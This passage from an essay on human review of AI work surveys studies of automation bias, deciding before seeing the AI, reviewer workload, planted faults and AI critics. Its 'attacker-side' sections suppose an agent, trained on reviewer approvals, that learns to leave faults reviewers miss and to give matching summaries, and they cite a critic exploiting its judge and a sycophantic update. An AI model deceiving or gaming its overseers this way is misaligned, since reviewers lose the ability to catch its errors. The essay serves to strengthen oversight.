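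*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for these three designs did not differ significantly, so the table pools them.

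| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People may have trusted correct suggestions less, but a difference this small could be due to chance. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

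In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested having people decide before they see the AI's answer, without other safeguards. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI also gave its assessment, which contradicted the statements in the last of three cases. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. Both groups could then confirm or change their judgements. After this step, 43% of the those who had judged first were right, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Deciding first improved people's initial judgements, but seeing the AI's answer undid most of the benefit. A company might do better to record the first judgement and send any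 disagreement with the AI to another reviewer.

People seem to keep to a first answer more firmly when they are more confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident. These figures come from only 27 people.

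A reviewer who decides first can also influence the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could again be chance. Those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them, so the AI's second opinion partly repeated the doctor's. A company can avoid this by not showing the AI the reviewer's verdict. Deciding first also took about 15% longer among doctors who followed the instructions.

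If a reviewer judges the work before reading the AI's explanation, the explanation can't sway that judgement, however the AI was trained. Deciding first should therefore keep some value against persuasive wrong answers. But training can also affect the work itself. If it leads the AI to leave only faults that the reviewer wouldn't think to look for, the reviewer will at first judge the work to be fine, and the AI's summary will match that judgement.

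### Limiting the load

Victim-side researchers would also limit how much each person reviews and for how long, because time pressure seems to increase people's reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time stress.

The case for shorter shifts is weaker. Experts reading mammograms showed no measurable decline over 200 cases, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Sending people fewer cases may achieve more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system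 better indicated which of its answers were doubtful. For a company with 1,000 changes a day, that would mean 96 fewer reviews a day.

Reducing the load can move work or errors elsewhere. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. This halved the number of independent human readings without reducing the number of cancers detected, but 38% more cases went to arbitration.

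Errors can move from the reviewer to the check in the same way. In the earlier example, a reviewer who reads 1,000 changes a day and catches 70% of the five faults misses an average of 1.5. Suppose an automated check clears 700 of the changes, and the reviewer, with more time for the other 300, now catches 90% of the faults among them. If the check wrongly clears one fault a day, the average total missed is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, barely fewer than before.

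If developers train the agent with that check in place, the agent may learn to produce faults that the check misses. A daily cap on the agent's submissions is harder to get around, because it stops the agent from gaining approvals by overloading reviewers. An attacker-side researcher therefore has a reason to support a cap too, although it doesn't help with faults that reviewers would miss even when rested. A cap also slows the work, and may achieve little if managers keep rewarding speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

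### Planting known faults

Airport security systems add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. This measures how often screeners catch them and makes targets less rare. A company could do the same with faulty code changes, as long as it removes them before release.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judgement in science. Researchers establish the right answer independently, introduce one known error, and compare the results of a neutral request with those of an explicit instruction to audit the work. The same comparison would be useful for testing human reviewers. A reviewer who finds a planted error only when told to audit has the necessary knowledge but doesn't normally use it.

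*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments (d′ of about 1.1, c of about 0.7). Like Joel, they had some ability to detect errors but were reluctant to object. They also revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI's assessment contained a planted error (21%) than when it was correct (17%). A company that plants faults should therefore record what reviewers do about them as well as what they notice.

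Confidence is a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

The evidence that planted faults keep reviewers attentive is more mixed. In the search experiments described earlier, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection but also false alarms. If the company added ten faulty changes a day, the share of faulty changes would rise only from 0.5% to about 1.5%, which may be too little to alter what reviewers expect.

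Planting ten faults a day is more useful for measuring the reviewer's catch rate. A month would give about 200 planted faults, enough to estimate a 70% catch rate to within about six percentage points. But if only ten of those faults involved a missing permission check and the reviewer caught seven, the true catch rate for that type of fault could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

Planting faults to test reviewers makes sense under both models, but the choice of faults differs. A victim-side researcher would plant typical faults, to learn how reviewers perform in normal conditions. Reviewers could keep scoring well on this test while an agent trained on their approval got better at producing faults nobody had thought to plant. An attacker-side researcher would therefore keep adding faults that reviewers had missed in the agent's own work and that slower, more expert checking had later found.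 This takes more work, and it still leaves out any faults the experts miss.

### AI critics that point out flaws

An AI critic saves attention and supplies missing knowledge in the victim-side model, while in the attacker-side model it acts as an opponent to a misleading AI. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, and Shi and colleagues hope to combine human and AI judgement so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Combining them does not guarantee this. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, panels with AI assistance approved more of the unsafe plans than panels without it.

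Radiologists who use software that marks suspicious areas on a scan are in a similar position. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung cancer screening, found that it generally helped trained radiologists detect more but made them worse at clearing healthy patients. For growths large enough to need action, the detection rate rose by 5 to 13 percentage points and the rate of correct clearance fell by 3 to 6. The same trade-off would look worse in code review, where faults are rare. If five of 1,000 daily changes were faulty, a ten-point rise in detection would catch one more fault every two days, while a five-point drop in correct clearance would add about 50 false alarms a day.

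Inexperienced reviewers may be the most easily misled. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of brain scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group's figures come from only 30 readings.

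A critic can also say that something is fine when it isn't. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how well AI models found security faults in code when given notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing check was present, which is the mistake that would hide the fault in the order page. These false assurances lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models usually looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

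Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. One model gained only five points against false assurances when it had to commit to a verdict before seeing the notes. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 66% when it verified each claim in a separate step and was then shown which claims the code contradicted. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain could be due to chance. People may not share the models' pattern, since false alarms did sway the inexperienced readers of brain scans. Still, it would be sensible for a critic to list possible flaws without certifying that everything else is sound.

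More information doesn't necessarily make a better critic. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), elaborate records of how the work was done led some AI overseers to reject correct work, though the records did not make overseers miss more errors.

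Critics are the only safeguard of these five with direct evidence about training. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments, a critic kept a model's accuracy from collapsing while the model trained against a fixed AI judge, although the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It is unknown whether the same would happen with human judges.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose the reviewer of the order page rejects the change because its variable names are confusing. The agent renames the variables and resubmits, and the reviewer approves. The rejection would count as a success in a record of verdicts, although the reviewer never noticed the missing permission check. If the agent was learning from these verdicts, it learned to choose better names.

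Datasets with annotated flaws can expose this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long answers to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Some answers are correct, and experts have marked where the error is or described it for most of the flawed ones. Researchers can score a judge separately on whether its verdict is right and whether it identified the actual error.

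The two scores can differ a lot. In one of the coding datasets, which contains arguments about whether a program is correct, human experts scored 0.89 out of 1 on verdicts but identified the actual problem in only 60% of the flawed arguments. The best AI model scored 0.97 on verdicts and identified 77% of the problems. When an argument reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, experts identified the flaw 26% of the time and the best model 40%. Experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the apparent failures may come from ambiguity.

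The datasets suit the joined view because they can show why a safeguard works. If judges become more accurate during debates, researchers can check whether the debaters are pointing out real flaws or winning with specious arguments. A debate that exposes real flaws seems more likely to keep working after further training. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws in their datasets are partly artificial and may differ from those that a deceptive model or one trained in debate would produce.

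Expert annotations are also expensive and can lose their value quickly. By the time the paper appeared, models already matched or beat estimated human expert performance on most of the datasets. The datasets can still test weaker judges, but testing people against the best current models would require harder ones. Requiring reasons also slows daily work, and it might lead a company to dismiss the concerns of reviewers who sense a problem but can't name it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were in that position before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

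### Typical conditions or trained opponents first

Both sides would therefore measure overseers against known faults before relying on them. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can create an illusion of control if there are no ways to evaluate it. The two sides disagree about whether the next step should be to improve the conditions in which overseers normally work or to train an AI to get past overseers and see what fails.

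The case for starting with typical conditions is that people already approve many things they shouldn't, even without an opponent. Improvements would help immediately, and the experiments can be cheap. *To Trust or to Think* paid participants about $10 an hour. These experiments also provide the baseline needed for experiments with an opponent.

The case for starting with opponents is that a safeguard may pass ordinary tests but fail once an AI has trained against it. A developer who discovers this late has already paid for the safeguard and, worse, may have released a system because the safeguard seemed to work.

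Opponent experiments need far more human judgement, however. A generous version of the training experiment with live judges described earlier would take about 830 hours, which would cost $8,300 at $10 an hour. Judges with specialist knowledge cost more. Everett and colleagues offered senior doctors $199 for a one-hour session, and at that rate the experiment would cost about $165,000. Frozen AI judges can cheaply screen out the weakest safeguards so that people only need to test the rest, although a safeguard that fails with an AI judge might still have worked with people.

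The results of opponent experiments also go out of date sooner. A safeguard that withstands this year's debater may not withstand next year's, so successful tests have to be repeated with each generation of models, though failures remain informative. Findings about people should last longer, especially when the AI was simulated, as in *To Trust or to Think*, but people change too. In a 2024 study, about 32% of the doctors were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in Everett and colleagues' trial, which used the same cases a year later.

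Some would rather spend the money on making the AI trustworthy, so that oversight matters less. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They also don't think that training the AI on users' preferences will protect oversight, because users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical.

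The better order probably depends on how soon the AI will train against the safeguard. In an invented example, a company's reviewers wrongly approve 100 changes a month. Deciding first would cut this to 50, but it would rise to 95 once developers retrained the agent with that safeguard in place. A critic would cut it to 80 and keep it there, preventing 240 false approvals over a year. Deciding first would prevent 50 a month before the retraining and five a month after, so it would prevent more over the year only if the retraining were more than four months away.

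A company that uses a finished model and never passes on its reviewers' verdicts for training can reasonably start by testing its safeguards under typical conditions. The model may already have learned to make faults that people miss, but it won't adapt to this company's safeguards. A developer that trains on reviewers' approvals every few weeks has much more reason to test against a trained opponent first, because a safeguard that works only on ordinary errors may not help it for long.
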